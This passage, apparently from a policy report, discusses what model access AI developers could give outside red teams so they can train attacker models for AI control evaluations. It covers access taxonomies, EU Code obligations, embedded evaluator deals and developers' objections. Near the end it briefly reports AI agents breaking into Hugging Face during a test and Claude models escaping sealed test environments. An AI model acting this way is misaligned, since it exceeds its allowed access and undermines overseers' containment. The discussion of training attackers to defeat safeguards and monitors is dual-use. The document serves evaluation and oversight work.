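The team should also keep a log of how it developed the attacker. The International Network recommends that evaluators record each change they make to their methods during an evaluation, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The log would show whether the team stopped because its attacker had stopped improving or because it ran out of money.

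Some of this material is too sensitive to publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. A red team could publish its counts and a general description of its training data, and let a trusted institute inspect the examples. The developer needs the details of successful attacks to repair its safeguards, but if it plans to repeat the test, it should get them only after the repeat. The guidance also recommends that evaluators declare their relationship with the developer. For a red team, this should include any payment, free computing or special permission to train the attacker.

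The headline claim should name the attacker too. After 100 failed runs, evaluators could write, "An attacker made by supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 failed in all 100 independent runs, so its success rate on tasks like these is probably below 3%. We did not test an attacker trained with reinforcement learning." Summarizing the same result as "The safeguards stop at least 97% of attacks" would be misleading.

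## What access could developers give outside evaluators beyond the public service?

A developer can let an outside red team build a much stronger attacker without handing over the model's weights. From least to most access, the options are a helpful-only model, fine-tuning without content filters, a custom loss function, reinforcement learning, and full access on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside evaluators access to their internal systems, but it was unclear whether those evaluators could train a model.

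### Three ways of classifying access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five categories: sampling text from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as its training data. It divides fine-tuning into supervised training, training with a custom loss, and reinforcement learning.

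They then examined how 66 AI safety papers, collected in April 2023, used models. Nineteen of the papers were on alignment, which is work on making models behave as users want. Almost three quarters of those 19 involved fine-tuning, and none of the 19 used an API. The researchers either worked on their own organisation's models or downloaded open ones.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said access often decided which projects they pursued. One said that if a project depended on fine-tuning and there was no practical way to do it, "I basically won't be able to do the project". Several thought sampling was still enough for many evaluations, but some expected deeper access to matter more as systems became more capable.

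Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a research API for outsiders. It would offer at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible methods for trusted researchers who could show they needed them. It would also keep old models available after new ones came out, so other groups could repeat control tests that used them.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box auditors' findings depend too much on which inputs they think to try. These auditors also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it, so a red team might not know which of the two stopped an attack. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

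Casper and colleagues added two categories to the usual black-box, grey-box and white-box access. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as code, documents and internal test results. "De facto white-box" access lets auditors run any procedure on the model through an interface, but not copy its parameters. They say fine-tuning needs at least de facto white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access. Two developers could therefore promise grey-box access when only one of them allows fine-tuning, so a red team's contract should name the training methods the team can use.

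Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to the model with information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, helpful-only model, saved checkpoints, visible reasoning, safety filters that evaluators can switch off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, custom loss, full access to the filters |
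| Information | System prompt, outline of the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | Tool settings, detailed evaluation methods | Full internal reports, breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

A filtered commercial service doesn't even reach AL1. Its customers can fine-tune, which is a limited form of one AL2 ability, but they don't get a helpful-only model, switchable filters or the information that AL1 includes. No level lists RL separately, but AL3 would probably cover it, because a team that can sample from a model and write its own loss can build an RL loop, as Tinker's customers do.

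### What a control red team would gain

A helpful-only model would spare the red team from having to train away refusals, which can make a model less capable. The red team could also have it write attacks for another model to imitate. If the developer also switched off its ordinary safety filters, they wouldn't block the attacker's output before it reached the safeguards under test. The attacker model would still have had no practice at attacking. Misuse is the main risk at this level of access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. The developer can stop further misuse by closing the account, but the evaluator keeps any text already saved.

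Unfiltered fine-tuning would let the red team train on examples of sabotage that the public safety checks might reject. A company's auditors could also practise finding a flaw planted in the model they have to audit, instead of in an older or open-weight substitute. The attacker would still learn only by imitating examples. If the training files leaked, they could show other people how to misuse the model.

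AL2 also includes token probabilities, which can save a red team many runs. Suppose the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a particular harmful command at one point in a task. The team would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, but it could calculate the probability from token probabilities instead. This works only for text the team can specify in advance, so it doesn't give the total chance of an attack. Token probabilities can also reveal details of the model's architecture, such as its hidden dimension (the width of its internal layers).

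A custom loss would help the red team train an attacker that still does its assigned work well. One simple form is

L(θ) = L_attack(θ) + λ D(θ, θ₀)

where L_attack is the loss on the example attacks and D measures how far the model's answers to ordinary tasks have drifted from the original's. The parameters are θ₀ before training and θ during it. If λ is zero, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Raising λ protects more of the model's general ability but makes the attack harder to learn.

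Charnock and colleagues put custom losses at AL3, alongside activations and gradients, which could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. But a developer that copied Tinker's design could let evaluators use a custom loss without showing them activations or gradients. Evaluators would learn little beyond the token probabilities they already get at AL2, so offering custom losses probably reveals less than their placement at AL3 suggests.

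RL would give the red team an attacker that had learned from scored attempts at the task, which none of the shallower options can provide. To make those attempts realistic, the developer would have to run its safeguards, or a faithful copy, throughout training. Training would produce a current model trained to defeat those safeguards and a record of every attempt that worked. The record would be dangerous if it leaked, even without the model. The developer could keep both on its servers and delete the model after the test, but then nobody could repeat the same test.

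Full access would let the red team test monitors that read the attacker's internal activity, and check that activity for signs that the attacker was deliberately underperforming. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to provide it. Auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. They could also use an interface that runs their procedures remotely. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model they can access completely, then send the finished code to run on the real one. A red team could debug its training code this way before using any of the developer's computing time.

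A team working through an interface has to trust that the developer has connected it to the right model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels that describe how far an audit relies on the company's word, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify which methods that includes. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In their interpretation, these standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. They also warn that following best practice isn't necessarily enough to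 comply.

Charnock and colleagues base their case for requiring a helpful-only model on the Code's rules for monitoring a model after release. Those rules entitle evaluators to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations and to the models' visible reasoning. They argue that the same access is proportionate before release.

The case for fine-tuning is less direct. The Code requires tests of safety mitigations under adversarial pressure, which Charnock and colleagues say may call for fine-tuning. They cite supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI offered in 2023 as evidence that this is already the state of the art, but they don't say whether it was unfiltered. A developer could reasonably reply that this doesn't establish a duty to let outsiders train an attacker.

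The AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. OpenAI's withdrawal of its public fine-tuning service weakens this case for access to its newer models. But a control red team has reasons to train an attacker whether or not customers can fine-tune.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. That may be enough for a prompted attacker, but training one could take longer. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months finding good fine-tuning settings. A red team that had to find these settings from scratch could use up its 20 days before attacking anything, so it should ask for the developer's training code and settings as well as permission to train. The model may also change during that time, leaving the team with an attacker built from a version that the developer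 never releases.

### What evaluators have received

In 2025, evaluators often had much less time than the 20 business days the Code recommends. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they add in a footnote that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety classifiers, the models that block harmful prompts and answers. OpenAI also confirmed to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

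METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR test internal models with their reasoning visible and study non-public evidence about the risks of AI agents. The companies decided which of this evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the report. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, although this may be the period METR assessed and not the time it had with the models.

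METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report and a draft of its internal review, and let METR interview key employees. For a later review, METR had five passages that were missing from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is outside-the-box access, which helps evaluators judge a company's argument but doesn't give them a model to use as the attacker in a control evaluation.

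In 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff for 16 weekdays, from 21 July to 11 August. They found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

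Two people who had the code found these weaknesses in about three weeks, so a red team looking for weaknesses might benefit more from information about the safeguards than from permission to train an attacking model. Training is still useful for estimating how often a model would find and exploit one without an expert's help.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies have started, but Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the pledge than anything OpenAI has announced.

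The table compares METR's position at Anthropic, as Reuters described it in October, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which thezvi quoted in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Not stated | Four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records |
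| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed selection |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them publicly | Can cover evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it is unfavourable |

METR might be able to train a model at Anthropic if the company's risk assessment teams can, but Reuters doesn't report whether those teams can. At OpenAI, METR is studying bad behaviour in the company's largest RL run. OpenAI says METR can sample from the run's checkpoints and conduct "elicitation experiments". These might include fine-tuning, though OpenAI doesn't say so. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of its monitors, which could be a good time to negotiate permission to train an attacker.

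OpenAI's other assessors have different tasks, none of which requires building an attacker. Goodfire is analysing models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that nobody can access the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. If someone not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI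 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides).

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

Employees may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators at all. Before signing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

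Anthropic's other arrangements are more limited. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator, although the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objects to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

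In September, six technology companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. No uniform rules govern such work, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between companies and evaluators as lopsided. A red team that wants to train an attacker still needs the developer's consent.

### The developers' objections

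Theft of the weights is the most serious objection, because a developer can't get them back once somebody has copied them. This is a strong reason not to send weights to an outside team, but a much weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning, custom losses and RL, which the developer can run on its own servers.

The security objection is stronger when it comes to showing outsiders a model's internals. Casper and colleagues point out that keeping the weights private isn't always enough, because someone might reconstruct them from certain combinations of weights and activations. They say that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is an open research problem. Secure enclaves, which process data without revealing it, might help, but Charnock and colleagues say they probably need to become more efficient first. On-site work avoids some of these problems. In the summer exercise at OpenAI,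 the two researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they have seen. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator could unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to the other. Developers can use nondisclosure agreements, limit the most sensitive material to a few people, and require a waiting period before evaluators join a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they doubt that, without new legal rules, a company could give outside auditors the same incentives to keep secrets as its employees have.

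Protecting secrets can also weaken the published result, because information that is valuable to a competitor may also be important for judging a risk. After the summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. METR's right to dispute redactions at Anthropic is better, but if the two disagree, readers still have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

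Developers also worry that somebody will misuse a helpful-only model or a model trained to act as an attacker. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers, and only as much as each project needs. A board independent of the company's research could decide each case. They admit it would be difficult to agree on who qualifies and what counts as research. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything evaluators do, but a log may reveal misuse only after the harm is done.

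A dangerous model can also cause harm without a malicious evaluator. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Claude models got onto the open internet from test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off. A model trained to cause harm could make such an accident worse. These risks give developers good reason to insist on strict isolation, especially for RL, and give the red team good reason to ask for proof that the isolation works, starting with a harmless model.

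The objection that outside access takes too much staff time is weaker for the shallower kinds of access. If a helpful-only model already exists, the developer mainly has to vet the evaluators and supervise its use. Unfiltered fine-tuning may need little new engineering where a training service is already running. RL needs much more, because engineers have to connect the model, the test environment and the safeguards, then keep them working through thousands of attempts. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to shorten negotiations, which would reduce the paperwork but not the engineering. A developer could avoid some of the engineering by letting the red team use its internal training systems, limited to the functions the test needs.
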